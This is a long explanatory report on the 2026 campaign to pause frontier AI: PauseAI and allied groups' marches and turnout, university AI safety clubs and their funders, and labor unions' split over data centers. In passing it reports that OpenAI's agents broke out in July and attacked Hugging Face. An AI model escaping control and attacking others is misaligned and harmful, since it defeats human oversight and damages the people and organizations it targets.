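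Local organizers also traded methods. One had talked to people in the line for a music festival, and others immediately planned to do the same. Another had spent weeks following up with a representative's office until the staff agreed to help. All of this is useful training for persuading politicians and strangers. Published descriptions of the three events include little about taking a resolution to a union branch or a congregation, although much of the support for the Nuclear Freeze began that way.

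### Whether volunteers stay

PauseAI's leaders say that people who receive real responsibility tend to stay, but they have not given figures to support this. There appear to be no public figures on repeat attendance, how many listed groups still meet, or how long organizers stay. Some of this data may exist, since the German chapter tracks its local groups against performance targets and the global office was setting up a database of contacts in 2026. Before Activoice, though, the global office could not count how many people took part in a campaign.

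The leaders admit that some chapters folded when one or two volunteers got busy or moved away. The British protests show how much can depend on one person. Turnout fell in February 2025, and Miller said he had been busy and had put far less work into organizing that protest. He added that attendance always depends on the effort put into it.

Miller also gave the closest thing to a retention figure. In spring 2026 about 20 British volunteers spent more than three hours a month on behind-the-scenes work, and perhaps 100 would fairly reliably come to an event when asked. A small group can be enough to start a protest, as the CORE chapter that began the Tallahassee sit-ins had 18 dues-paying members. But those members had a black college around them, where students could see one another joining, while Miller's 20 volunteers have a list of e-mail addresses instead of a community like that.

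### The London alliance with Pull the Plug

On 28 February 2026 PauseAI UK and a newer group, Pull the Plug, marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google. Frieda Lurken, who helped found Extinction Rebellion, and Harry Atkinson, who used to work on film stories, had set up Pull the Plug at the end of 2025, according to Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'*. The group wants legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how AI develops, and it campaigns mainly about harms that people can already see. PauseAI contributed three years' experience of organizing and the march's main demand, that the heads of AI companies publicly support a pause, while Pull the Plug brought people who would probably not have marched about extinction. PauseAI (2026) also named Assemble, which promotes citizens' assemblies, as a member of the coalition.

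The crowd was mixed. Transformer found people worried about water use and data centers, as well as a group of three picture-book authors and illustrators. One marcher estimated that about half the placards carried PauseAI's messages and a third carried Pull the Plug's. Fear of extinction had brought this marcher to a first protest, but the marcher disliked most of the speeches, including one about monopolies and another that treated nuclear power as bad. The marcher disliked the chants telling chief executives and "techbros" to get back in the basement even more, and would consider another PauseAI protest but probably not a joint one with a group like Pull the Plug. PauseAI UK's volunteers later argued at length in their own chat about whether to use the word "techbro".

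The organizers and some participants also disagreed about what happened after the march, when people discussed their concerns at about a dozen tables. PauseAI's leaders reported that those who had come about present-day harms moved toward a pause without prompting. At the unhappy marcher's table, three of the six people worried mainly about extinction and three about other things. People at another table reported that they all agreed on only one thing, which was wanting a way to hide the AI buttons in apps such as WhatsApp.

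Miller thought PauseAI and Pull the Plug were present in equal numbers. Another participant guessed from online sign-ups that there were three people from Pull the Plug for every one from PauseAI, though Miller says PauseAI had more sign-ups and that many people came for both. On either estimate, Pull the Plug brought at least half the crowd, but it was too new to have many members. Its supporters probably came from older activist networks like the one Lurken had helped to build. A long-standing Extinction Rebellion supporter recognized in the crowd the sort of people who go to most left-wing protests. Global Action Plan, an older group that the organizers listed as a supporter, was coordinating demonstrations against data centers that weekend, so many of its people were probably elsewhere.

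By autumn the two groups were organizing separately. Pull the Plug planned a march for 5 December 2026, calling for regulation and democratic oversight rather than a pause. On its form, *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, people give the organization they belong to and choose a trade union, student, climate, anti-racist or LGBTQ+ bloc to march in. The group also offered buses, for which groups of friends could pay what they liked. This is much closer to Oberschall's bloc recruitment than anything PauseAI has tried, although there will be a trade union bloc only if a union decides to fill it.

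### Stop the AI Race and StopAI

Stop the AI Race has no comparable structure of chapters. Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher and filmmaker, went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2025 and then began organizing marches in San Francisco. His group's only demand, according to Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026), was that every major laboratory's chief executive commit to pausing frontier development if every other major laboratory credibly does the same. An executive can agree to this without losing ground to a competitor, and Demis Hassabis had already come close to agreeing.

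One energetic organizer can move fast because there is no council to consult. Trazzi's first march, in March 2026, drew nearly 200 people by his own count. On 11 July he led a larger one with PauseAI, StopAI, QuitGPT and other partners, according to Rote Fahne News' *San Francisco*. Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*, which relies on the San Francisco Chronicle, describes a crowd of students, AI professionals and longtime residents. On a Thursday morning in September, with Coxon's warning still in the news, about two dozen people rallied outside a software conference, according to *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026).

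The group called protests in about 20 cities for 14 November, five days before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet, and asked the two presidents to negotiate a treaty banning superintelligence. In Paris, Clémence Peyrot, who runs PauseAI's French chapter, gave reporters the turnout, according to La Nación's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera*. A single organizer in San Francisco could choose the date and the slogan, but he seems to have needed another group's chapter to hold the march, at least in Paris.

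StopAI began in the San Francisco area in 2024 and relies on civil disobedience. Its supporters have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, and some have gone to court for it. This gets news coverage with very few people and fits Piven and Cloward's argument for disruption, but a dozen people in a doorway cost a company far less than a strike would. The risks also keep the group small. Doug McAdam studied people who had applied to join Freedom Summer, the dangerous 1964 voter registration campaign in Mississippi. All of them believed in the cause, and those who went differed from those who dropped out mainly in their ties to other participants and their experience of activism. A new group asking strangers to risk arrest has few such ties to draw on.

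One person's conduct can also badly damage a small group. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a reported threat from a man who had been active in StopAI. StopAI said that he had renounced nonviolence and that it had cut ties with him. PauseAI treats any association with violence as potentially catastrophic and tells its volunteers to follow the law strictly, yet it and StopAI were both partners in the July march. A union leader invited to such a march would want to know which other groups were taking part.

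### How many people marched

In November, PauseAI UK also led "hundreds" of people through London, and most of those interviewed talked about extinction, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*. On 19 November, when Anthropic went public at a valuation of about $2 trillion, small groups protested in New York and San Francisco, and police arrested several people in New York, according to El Badil's *احتجاجات في نيويورك وسان فرانسيسكو تزامناً مع طرح أنثروبيك المالي الضخم* (2026).

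| Date (2026) | Place | Organizers | Partners | Turnout | Who counted or reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | London | PauseAI UK, Pull the Plug | Assemble and others | 300 at the peak, 500 over the whole day | Transformer for the peak, Pull the Plug for the day; PauseAI said more than 300 |
| March | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | None reported | Nearly 200 | Trazzi, the organizer |
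| 11 July | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | PauseAI, StopAI, QuitGPT, AI Action, Evitable | 200 to 400 | More than 200 in Hindustan Times, about 350 in Rote Fahne News, about 400 in Financial Express |
| 17 September | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | None reported | About 24 | Torrez |
| 14 November | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | None reported | About 150 | La Nación, from the news agency AFP |
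| 14 November | Paris | Stop the AI Race | PauseAI's French chapter | About 100 | The French chapter's director |
| 14 November | Montreal, Berlin, Washington and other cities | Stop the AI Race | Not reported | No total found | |
| November | London | PauseAI UK | None reported | "Hundreds" | Yeni Şafak |
| 19 November | New York | Not reported | Not reported | About 30 | El Badil |
| 19 November | San Francisco | Two groups, one called Ban RSI | Not reported | About 90 | El Badil |

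Nobody seems to have counted any of these crowds systematically, and Miller says it was impossible to see everyone at once in London in February. Still, it is fairly clear that turnout in San Francisco was no higher in November than in March, even though the July breakout, Coxon's resignation and the congressional election had happened in between. Some people who would have traveled to San Francisco may have protested nearer home on 14 November. But even if each of the 20 or so cities had matched Paris, the total would have been only about 2,000.

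Miller believes British protests have roughly doubled in size every seven months. A critic pointed out that half of February's crowd had come with Pull the Plug, and that without them attendance at four protests since late 2023 was more like 20, 20, 40 and 150. Miller accepted most of this and said he had not meant seven months as a precise figure. Even at that pace, growing from 300 marchers to the million he imagines in one scenario would take nearly 12 doublings, or almost seven years. He expects a serious AI accident to make that happen sooner.

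### Whether to found new groups at all

The September surge is the best argument for having founded PauseAI. When tens of thousands of frightened people looked for something to join, PauseAI already had a name that made its goal clear, a website that could collect their details, and people who had been answering journalists' questions for three years. Fournes and his colleagues had predicted this, arguing that a movement has to exist before the crisis that makes it popular, and that politicians who privately agree need to hear from voters first. Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian member of the European Parliament, had told them much the same. The Nuclear Freeze also depended on small peace groups that had kept going through years of little public interest.

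A dedicated group also keeps the demand for a pause from being neglected. Unions worry about jobs and environmental groups about electricity, and a pause on frontier AI could easily become a low priority for either. PauseAI is named for the demand, which would make it hard to drop. Its campaigns have also built ties with some larger organizations. The French chapter signed up six partner organizations for a campaign on AI and employment, though how many of their members took part is unknown.

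By contrast, three years of work had produced a core of about 20 people in the country where PauseAI's protests were largest. The September sign-ups did not quickly change that. If "tens of thousands" meant only 20,000 and the November march drew 500, at most one in 40 of those who had signed up came, and the real share was probably lower. Some lived far from London, and some will take part in other ways. But an organizer who asks for a show of hands at a weekly meeting would expect a larger share to turn up.

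PauseAI's control over its message may also deter the organizations it needs. Chapters may not contradict the shared documents, and they pass press requests to the central organization. Those are reasonable rules for volunteers who are new to politics, but a union with its own elected leaders and its own views on AI will not accept them. It can only be a partner, as Pull the Plug was, and its own speakers will probably annoy some of the people who came to talk about extinction. PauseAI's leaders have so far put most of their effort into growing chapters. They might have achieved more by spending more of that time helping members of unions and churches raise the pause in those organizations, where they already had a vote.

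## University AI safety groups

Many of the AI safety groups where PauseAI looks for members are student clubs. They meet regularly, have money for food, and gain new students every autumn. Their members were worried about an AI catastrophe before most of the public had heard of the idea. The clubs were the closest thing the pause campaign had to an established base of supporters, yet hardly any of them seem to have organized a protest.

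### Reading courses, research and jobs

Many AI safety groups grew out of student groups for effective altruism. Around 2022, *AI Safety University Groups* listed nine universities, including Oxford, MIT and Stanford, where students had run the same introductory reading course. By 2024 there were about 70 groups worldwide, according to *AI Safety University Organizing*, which summarizes the opinions of organizers from 13 of them. Most American campuses still have none. *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders* (Chin and Rodskog, 2026) counted groups at 37 of the country's top 100 universities.

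Most students join through an "introductory fellowship", a reading course of about seven weeks. A facilitator leads a handful of students through a syllabus, often based on courses from BlueDot Impact, a training nonprofit. Technical courses cover topics such as how to work out what a neural network is computing, and policy courses cover regulation. Many students skip the reading, so nine of the eleven organizers who voted on the question at a 2024 workshop preferred to have everyone read during the session.

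The group at Georgia Tech, in Atlanta, has published unusually full figures. Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative's *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* gives these numbers for its courses:

| Course | Applied | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical, fall | 150 | about 58 | 39% |
| Policy, fall | 94 | about 22 | 23% |
| Technical, spring | 88 | 68 | 77% |
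| Policy, spring | 27 | 21 | 78% |

In the fall the group turned away two-thirds of applicants, partly because it lacked the capacity to teach them. About half the students in technical courses and about 15% of those in policy courses dropped out. In the previous year's report, *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, the organizers estimated that fewer than one in five people who took the course became engaged members. The group now has 50 to 100 active members.

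Students who stay can join research projects, hear visiting speakers or go on trips to meet people in the field. The group expected only two of its six student research projects to produce something publishable, and both took longer than planned. Organizers elsewhere prefer to send members to outside programs, such as SPAR, which pairs students with mentors for part-time remote research, and MATS, a more competitive research fellowship. More than 15 Georgia Tech members got paid fellowships or full-time jobs in the field in 2025–26. One former organizer is now chief of staff at METR, a nonprofit that tests what frontier models can do.

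### How the funders measure success

For several years the main funder was Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. In July 2025 it handed the funding of most groups to Kairos, a nonprofit that began in 2024. Open Philanthropy said it still thought student groups were doing "extremely impactful work" and that Kairos could give organizers more active support.

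According to *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025), each group receives $500 to start, then a budget that its organizers draft with an experienced mentor. Some graduate students can also receive a stipend. In fall 2025 Kairos supported 65 organizers at 51 universities in 11 countries.

The funders describe the groups' purpose as supplying people to the field. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $886,285 to Kairos for group support, and its *Kairos Project AI Safety University Group Support* gives the grant's aim as improving "the talent pipeline for the field of AI safety". Organizers apply for money through Kairos' *Apply for a Pathfinder Support Grant*, which has boxes for speakers, reading groups, food, travel, computing power, workshop supplies, marketing and "other", but none for advocacy. Applicants can also give permission for their data to be shared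 with organizations that are recruiting.

In 2026 Coefficient Giving gave Kairos $50 million for two years. In announcing the grant, Kairos (2026) gave as its main evidence of success that about 80 people had gone from its programs into full-time jobs at core AI safety organizations. Staff used an AI agent to search for former participants, then checked each case by hand. They acknowledged that it was hard to know how many would have found such jobs anyway. Organizing a march would not raise this count, nor would persuading a hundred classmates to support a pause if they then worked in other fields.

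The Kairos grant is $25 million a year, more than 80 times the $300,000 a year that PauseAI Global said it needed to keep operating. Only part of the grant will reach student groups, but a student who wants to work on AI risk will find far more money for a research career than for protest.

### Why the groups rarely protest

The Georgia Tech organizers do much of what Hahrie Han found in the most active civic associations. They hold about four one-to-one conversations a week with new people, pair each new organizer with an experienced one, and end every meeting by telling members what they could do next. At the 2024 workshop, all the organizers agreed that a group should hold social events every week or two. But the Georgia Tech group uses these methods to help a few people change careers, while Han's best chapters used them to get more people to act together. The group advises others to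 focus on "quality individuals" instead of recruiting widely.

Nine organizers at the workshop thought groups should accept fewer than about half of the applicants to their introductory courses, and two disagreed. All of them favored members-only events and removing inactive members. MIT AI Alignment asks prospective members to have completed an introductory course or have equivalent experience, and its board reviews each application. These rules make sense for a seminar, but they leave out people a march needs. Georgia Tech's group turned away about 164 applicants in one term, which would be a sizable turnout for a pause protest.

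Hopes of working at an AI company may also discourage protest. February's London march passed Meta's offices, and members of the Georgia Tech group have gone to Meta's alignment team and to a fellowship at Anthropic. A student who hopes for a similar position might not want a recruiter to see her protesting outside the office. The worry is plausible, but there seems to be no evidence that a company has rejected anyone for protesting. The companies' appeal is also easy to exaggerate, since only two of the 13 destinations that the Georgia Tech group lists are frontier developers. The others include research programs, a conservative think tank and the Georgia House of Representatives, though a research fellowship can later lead to a job at a frontier developer.

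### What organizers have argued about advocacy

*The short timelines strategy for AI safety university groups*, written by one organizer after a workshop in January 2025, set out the case for caution. Groups funded by Open Philanthropy could not take part in political or lobbying activities, so organizers had to read their agreements and ask if they were unsure. It is unclear whether this covered marches. American tax law limits lobbying by charities and forbids them to support candidates, but a protest that asks a company to stop training a model is neither. The funding rule may still have put off organizers who did not want to test it.

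The organizer's second worry was that the public would come to see AI safety as a left-wing cause. Surveys had found that people in the field mostly lean left, and so do most universities, so a successful campus campaign could make it harder to win over conservative lawmakers. The organizer acknowledged that universities had helped build the environmental and civil rights movements, and suggested opinion pieces and open letters with a nonpartisan message. The argument is weaker now that Democrats have won both chambers of Congress from Republicans, but President Trump can still veto a bill.

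Some people in the field object to protest itself. They think a slogan short enough for a placard leaves out the uncertainty in the argument, and that a crowd is a bad reason to change one's mind. The workshop organizers were open about their concerns, though. Nine wanted advertisements to mention catastrophic risk, and almost nobody disagreed. They were less willing to tell newcomers how pessimistic they were. Eight opposed being as truthful as possible about that and 3.5 were in favor, apparently because one person split a vote.

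Under the 2025 advice, a group might consider a protest if another "non-crazy" campus group was already planning one, a severe AI accident had happened, or a well-respected organization had called a national protest. The organizer's example of an accident was a rogue AI causing a pandemic, and nothing on that scale has happened. But other campus groups did plan protests in 2026. Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026) names two advocacy groups as sponsors of the 20 October walkout, and WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout calling for a pause* credits students from Dream Defenders, a racial justice group. Neither mentions an AI safety club, although short local reports could easily miss one.

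Organizers have become more political in other ways. Kairos reported in 2026 that many more people in its programs were doing political work, such as canvassing for candidates who care about AI safety. SPAR applications rose from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months, and many applicants across the field's programs mentioned events such as OpenAI's agents breaking out in July and attacking the AI company Hugging Face. Some participants dropped out of university to work on AI risk full time, which helps the field but takes the most committed students off campus.

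### Divestment campaigns and Sunrise hubs

Students who wanted universities to sell their fossil-fuel shares built the kind of campus movement that the pause campaign lacks. The divestment campaign began at Swarthmore College in Pennsylvania around 2011, and from late 2012 the climate organization 350.org took it to hundreds of campuses. Students could join by turning up to a meeting. They targeted their university's own board, which could grant the demand by a vote, and each refusal gave them a reason to come back. Swarthmore's board refused in 2013, and again in 2015 after students sat in for 32 days. At Harvard, 72% of the undergraduates who voted in a 2012 referendum supported divestment. Protesters delayed the football game against Yale in 2019, and in 2021 the university said it would let its remaining fossil-fuel investments run out.

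The campaign had little effect on the companies, because other investors bought the shares. But it trained activists, several of whom helped found the Sunrise Movement in 2017. Any three people could act in Sunrise's name if they accepted its principles. In November 2018, its members occupied the office of Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic leader in the House, to demand a Green New Deal. Police arrested 51 of them.

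A movement does not need a campus target. Sunrise's main demands were for Congress, and its local groups, or hubs, could act quickly without asking anyone for permission. That freedom makes protests easy to start, but turnout depends on other things. *UVA climate activists hold 'walkout' to 'rally for change' after Trump win*, from the conservative news site Campus Reform, describes a November 2024 walkout at the University of Virginia that the Sunrise chapter promoted on Instagram only the day before. A student who watched told local television that it was "not a big protest".

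Students have also protested against AI on campus, mostly over what their own institution was doing with it. On the day of the October walkout, a few dozen students at San Diego State University called on the California State University system to cancel its contract with OpenAI, according to KPBS's *SDSU students call on university system to cancel contract with OpenAI* (2026). The system first paid $17 million, during a budget crisis in which its campuses cut jobs, then renewed for three years at $39 million. At San Jose State, more than a dozen people protested against a new campus AI center backed by OpenAI and Nvidia, according to Fight Back! News' *San Jose students disrupt so-called “AI Center for Civic and Social Good”*. Students for a Democratic Society led the protest as part of a two-year campaign against companies with military contracts.

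The largest of these protests took place at an arts high school, the Educational Center for the Arts in New Haven. Nearly 200 students walked out in November 2026 after the school celebrated a student with an AI-generated poster he had not wanted, according to WSHU's *New Haven students walk out over AI, saying it has no place* (2026). He and another student started with a petition and drew more people than several marches for a pause, because every student knew the school and many feared for the same careers. As in the sit-ins of 1960, the target was close by and could have given the students what they wanted.

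None of these protesters asked the school or university to help stop frontier development, and ending a chatbot contract would not slow it. A campus AI safety group could ask its university to turn away recruiters from frontier laboratories, or to sell any shares in Anthropic, which went public in November. Either demand would antagonize the companies where some of its members want to work, whereas few fossil fuel divestment activists wanted jobs at companies like Exxon.

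Divestment groups existed to campaign, while AI safety groups exist to study a problem and train people to work on it, so comparing them is a little unfair. It is more useful to compare the two causes. By 2013, climate activists had both kinds of group on many campuses, while students who worried about frontier AI usually had only groups for study and training.

### The case for doing research

The organizers' best defense is that few people can do this work and each one can matter. Eighty more people would make a march of 300 look slightly larger, but 80 full-time researchers and policy staff could run several institutes. Kairos estimates that its most promising participants now begin to have an impact within five to nine months, rather than the one to three years it estimated earlier. In a 2023 survey cited by Chin and Rodskog, people working on catastrophic risks named university groups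 most often as an influence on their careers. The respondents had already entered the field, so the survey can't show how many would have done so without a group.

A pause would also need technical experts, because the new federal department in the Sanders–Casar bill would have to hire people who can test models. The Nuclear Freeze also relied on an expert to write its demand. A movement can divide the work between experts and protesters. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, calls this mix of strategies and tactics one of the main lessons of the climate movement.

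A commenter on the Kairos announcement objected that training more safety researchers could speed up AI development. In the commenter's example, progress needs one safety researcher for every nine people who make models more capable. Companies pay enough to fill the nine posts easily, so the shortage of safety researchers limits how fast they can go. A university organizer replied that Kairos screens for people who care about the outcome, and that safety work is neglected enough to justify some accidental help to the companies. The commenter was not satisfied, and wanted a serious program to encourage people to leave jobs where they were making things worse.

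The objection is right if safety problems hold companies back. Anthropic's November delay over safety concerns suggests that they sometimes do. More safety staff might have shortened the delay, found the problem sooner, or refused to sign off on the model. The objection does not apply to graduates who go to independent testers or governments, and most of Georgia Tech's listed placements are outside the companies.

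### Members who march on their own

Some group members have probably joined marches as individuals, since the July crowd in San Francisco included students and AI professionals. Organizers of the October walkout in Boston expected students from MIT and Harvard, which both have well-known AI safety groups. But they also expected people from Northeastern and Wellesley, which Chin and Rodskog had listed in July as having no such group. No published survey of marchers seems to cover group membership.

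The groups are large enough to make a difference if their leaders asked members to protest. If the groups at the 51 universities that Kairos supported in fall 2025 each had 50 active members, they would have about 2,500 in total, more than a generous estimate of the combined attendance at the 14 November protests. Most groups are probably smaller than Georgia Tech's, and their members are spread across 11 countries. But even a dozen students from each university would have doubled the crowd in several of the cities where a pause group marched in 2026.

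## Labor unions

University AI safety groups have a few thousand members in total, while the AFL-CIO, the federation to which most large American unions belong, represents nearly 15 million workers in 65 unions. Some of these unions protest for causes well beyond their own contracts, as the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) did at the No Kings protests. Union leaders have talked about AI for years, but until autumn 2026 most of their demands concerned how employers use it.

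### What unions have asked for

The AFL-CIO launched its "workers first" agenda in October 2025, according to SHRM's *AFL-CIO Launches Workers First Initiative on AI*. Liz Shuler, the federation's president, explained it at the National Press Club in Washington on 28 April 2026. She wants to limit electronic surveillance of workers, stop algorithms from discriminating, and make employers consult workers about new systems. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AFL-CIO President Calls AI 'Single Biggest Threat to Working People'* (2026), she described a worker who reported feeling ill and died after an AI system said to keep working or risk losing the job.

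Shuler also presented a survey of more than 1,200 workers. About half said their employers already used AI. About 95% wanted a person to make decisions about hiring, firing and pay, and 94% wanted to know if AI was monitoring them, but only 7% said their employer had disclosed such monitoring. The figures she released are all about AI at work, so they don't show how many union members would support a pause in frontier development.

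The same month, 40 organizations sent similar demands to Congress. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the unions, led the effort with the AFL-CIO's technology institute and two other groups. The signers included the AFL-CIO, the AFT, the Service Employees International Union and the Writers Guild of America West. They asked for national rules on AI in the workplace that would leave states free to go further (Economic Policy Institute, *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers*, 2026). President Trump had issued an order in December meant to block state AI laws.

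The letter does not mention a pause, or any danger from future systems escaping human control. The Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 pause letter, had still added its name by 7 May, supporting the unions' demands although its own were not included. Some union bodies have in turn signed the broader Pro-Human AI Declaration.

Unions have won the firmest limits on AI where they could stop work. Film and television writers struck for 148 days in 2023. The resulting contract bars studios from treating AI output as source material or making writers use AI. Actors struck for 118 days that year and won rules on consent and payment for digital replicas of performers.

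Nurses have had less success. National Nurses United rallied against hospital software that calculated how many hours of nursing a patient needed and automated the handover between shifts. Some hospitals agreed to negotiate over these systems, but the union has not been able to stop them altogether, according to *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI* (Hsu, 2026). The Teamsters, who represent many drivers, want the federal government to require a safety driver in every robotaxi.

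### Why the demands concern the workplace

American law requires unionized employers to bargain over pay, hours and working conditions. A hospital can agree to limit software that sets staffing levels, but it can't decide whether OpenAI trains a larger model. Most contracts forbid strikes while they are in force, and federal law forbids most strikes meant to put pressure on a company other than the employer. A union that wants a pause in frontier AI development can lobby for one or ask its members to march on their days off, but it can't easily use the strike, the tactic that won Hollywood writers their 2023 contract.

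Union officers also answer to the members who elect them. The Prindle Institute (2026), an ethics center, describes a tradition of business unionism, in which unions judge AI by its effect on their own members, not on workers in general. By that standard, electricians have reason to support data centers, writers have reason to oppose AI, and flight attendants have no reason to care either way. Yet Sara Nelson, president of the Association of Flight Attendants, has been among the most outspoken union leaders on AI, partly because employers can use it to monitor or replace workers. The Prindle Institute contrasts business unionism with social movement unionism, in which unions take up causes such as human rights and climate change.

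Contract bargaining also frustrates some of the union leaders who depend on it. At an event with Senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026, the AFT's president, Randi Weingarten, asked why unions should bargain over AI "contract by contract" when the issue was national, according to the AFT's account. She wanted Congress to write the rules. The other speakers, including the presidents of the United Auto Workers and the National Education Association, agreed that decisions about AI were too important to leave to billionaires or individual employers.

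### The split over data centers

Sanders used that April event to call for a moratorium on data centers, a proposal that has divided the unions more than any other on AI. The moratorium would halt construction until Congress passed safeguards, but it would not stop the training of models, so a union can support it and oppose a frontier pause, or the reverse.

About half a dozen union leaders stood with Sanders that day, but only Nelson and Jamie Brown, co-president of National Nurses United, explicitly supported a slowdown, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026).

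| Organization | Position on the data-center moratorium | Date (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| National Nurses United | Formally endorsed the bill | By June |
| American Association of University Professors | Endorsed it | By May |
| Association of Flight Attendants | President wanted a slowdown; no formal endorsement | June |
| AFT | Did not support it | May |
| AFL-CIO | Opposed it | June |
| International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers | Opposed it and asked members to lobby against it | May |

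The flight attendants' union may have gone further over the summer. In August, *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* (Arria, 2026), an article for the news site Truthout, listed the union among the bill's backers.

Brown called the growth of data centers a threat to public health, the environment and workers' rights. But construction workers earn income from building them. North America's Building Trades Unions, whose affiliates have more than 3 million members in the United States and Canada, has partnerships with OpenAI and Microsoft to build data centers and train workers. Todd Vachon, a labor researcher at Rutgers University, told Bloomberg Law that construction workers rely on their union to connect them to jobs, and live on unemployment benefits when there is no work.

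Mark McManus, who heads the plumbers' and pipefitters' union, told Fortune (2026) that the data centers would still get built if his members refused the work. AI companies make a similar argument against pausing on their own, but it is weaker against a legal moratorium, which would stop everyone at once.

In May 2026 the electricians' union sent a memo calling on all of its roughly 900,000 members to "mobilize now" and urge Congress to reject any ban on data-center construction. It also wrote sample social media posts for them. This seems to be the clearest case that year of a large union asking its whole membership to act on an AI question, and it asked them to support the construction. Construction unions also help companies locally by bringing supporters to city council meetings, where opponents of a data center are often better organized than the company.

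Whether the jobs will last is in dispute. Don Slaiman, a political coordinator for the electricians, says their contracts run years into the future and that data-center equipment will need upgrading for years afterward. Faiz Shakir, Sanders's chief political adviser, thinks a short burst of good union jobs would be a poor exchange for the many long-term jobs that AI may destroy. Both could be right, since the workers who gain would not be the ones who lose. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) argues that public hostility to AI has strengthened the construction unions' bargaining position, which they could use to demand job protection and a share of the profits.

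A frontier pause would probably meet some of the same resistance. Companies that could not train larger models would need fewer new data centers, though they would still need many to run the models they have. The building trades don't seem to have taken a public position on a frontier pause, so it is unclear how strongly they would oppose one.

The AFL-CIO needed a position that both nurses and electricians could accept. At its convention in Minneapolis in June 2026, delegates easily passed a resolution that left out the moratorium. They called for companies to build data centers with union labor and pay their share of energy and water costs, and for employers to disclose when they use AI in hiring. Eleanor Mueller, a Semafor reporter, then suggested to Shuler that she would not support something like a data-center moratorium. "No," Shuler replied. Nelson thought the resolution fell short,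 and said unions from every sector needed to meet and work out how AI affected each of them.

### Elections and political money

Shuler's plan for AI focuses mostly on elections and state legislatures. She told Mueller that the federation would work through its central labor councils, which bring together the unions in a city or region, to get members in front of state lawmakers. The federation also wanted to make AI a leading issue in the 2026 congressional elections and the 2028 presidential race.

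Unions have leverage in that race because their members knock on doors and make phone calls for Democratic candidates. In February 2026 Shuler went to Sacramento to support Lorena Gonzalez, who heads California's labor federation and accused Governor Gavin Newsom of leaving unions out of discussions about AI rules. Gonzalez said it would be hard to persuade union volunteers to support a candidate who did not care about their economic future, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Unions square off against AI — and Newsom — in push for regulations* (2026).

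Some unions, along with tech employees and parents, have also given money to the Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give to candidates) launched in June 2026. It started with $5 million, according to The Next Web's *A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking on Big Tech’s $100M war chest* (2026). Its main opponent, Leading the Future, had more than $100 million from backers including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In September, Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) put total political giving by AI companies and a few of their leaders and investors at over $180 million. That total includes money from both OpenAI and Anthropic, which haven't always wanted the same rules.

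On 7 October the Alliance began campaigning in competitive districts against candidates of both parties who had AI industry backing (Curi 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*). The same day Guardrails Action warned candidates that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" unless they committed to safety regulation (Gold 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*). Safety regulation is closer to the pause campaign's concerns than rules on hiring software, but it would let frontier development continue.

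### The teachers' union and its AI academy

The AFT's president called for a pause in frontier AI development less than 17 months after the union accepted money from AI companies. The union has about 1.8 million members, including teachers, school staff, university faculty, nurses and public employees.

The American Federation of Teachers' (AFT) work with AI companies grew out of a partnership that the AFL-CIO and Microsoft announced in December 2023. On 8 July 2025 the AFT and its New York City affiliate, the United Federation of Teachers, launched the National Academy for AI Instruction, which offers members free training and aims to train 400,000 educators. Its budget is $23 million over five years, with $12.5 million from Microsoft, $10 million from OpenAI and $500,000 from Anthropic. Randi Weingarten, who has led the AFT since 2008, told members that summer, "If we want it to be better,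 we have to engage," according to Education Week (2025).

Accounts differ on whose idea the academy was. Weingarten has said "We went to them, they didn't come to us," and credited the carpenters' union, among others, as a model. Truthout reports that Roy Bahat, who heads the venture capital firm Bloomberg Beta, first proposed it. Bahat wrote at the time that if they could work out how to train teachers on AI, "maybe we can figure it out for other occupations", an ambition that some teachers feared.

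Two New York chapter leaders, who are elected to represent union members in their schools, objected that the academy had started with little input from ordinary members. One of them, Kyle DeAngelis, gave Weingarten their open letter at a union event on 17 September 2025, along with a copy of Karen Hao's critical book about OpenAI. *An Open Letter to AFT President Randi Weingarten* (DeAngelis, 2025) called for the academy to teach members about racial bias in AI, the badly paid workers who help train chatbots, and the environmental cost of data centers, and not to be a "rubber stamp for tech companies". It did not ask her to return the money.

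Other critics on the left wanted a larger change. Lois Weiner, a writer and teacher union activist, told Truthout that union leaders had made these decisions without an informed debate among members. She thinks unions should dispute the idea that AI in schools is inevitable. Trevor Griffey, a labor historian and an officer of an AFT local in California, said the national union had put too much effort into helping teachers adapt and too little into building their power in school districts. None of these objections was about AI escaping human control. If any members were pressing the AFT to take up frontier risk in 2025, their complaints did not become public.

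### From classroom limits to rogue agents

By spring 2026 Weingarten was dealing with both the companies and their critics. She appeared at an OpenAI event in March with the president of the building trades federation, and with Sanders in April. In May she told reporters that the AFT had not called for a data-center moratorium, although its affiliate for university professors had endorsed one. "At this point, we are deferring to the AFL-CIO," she said.

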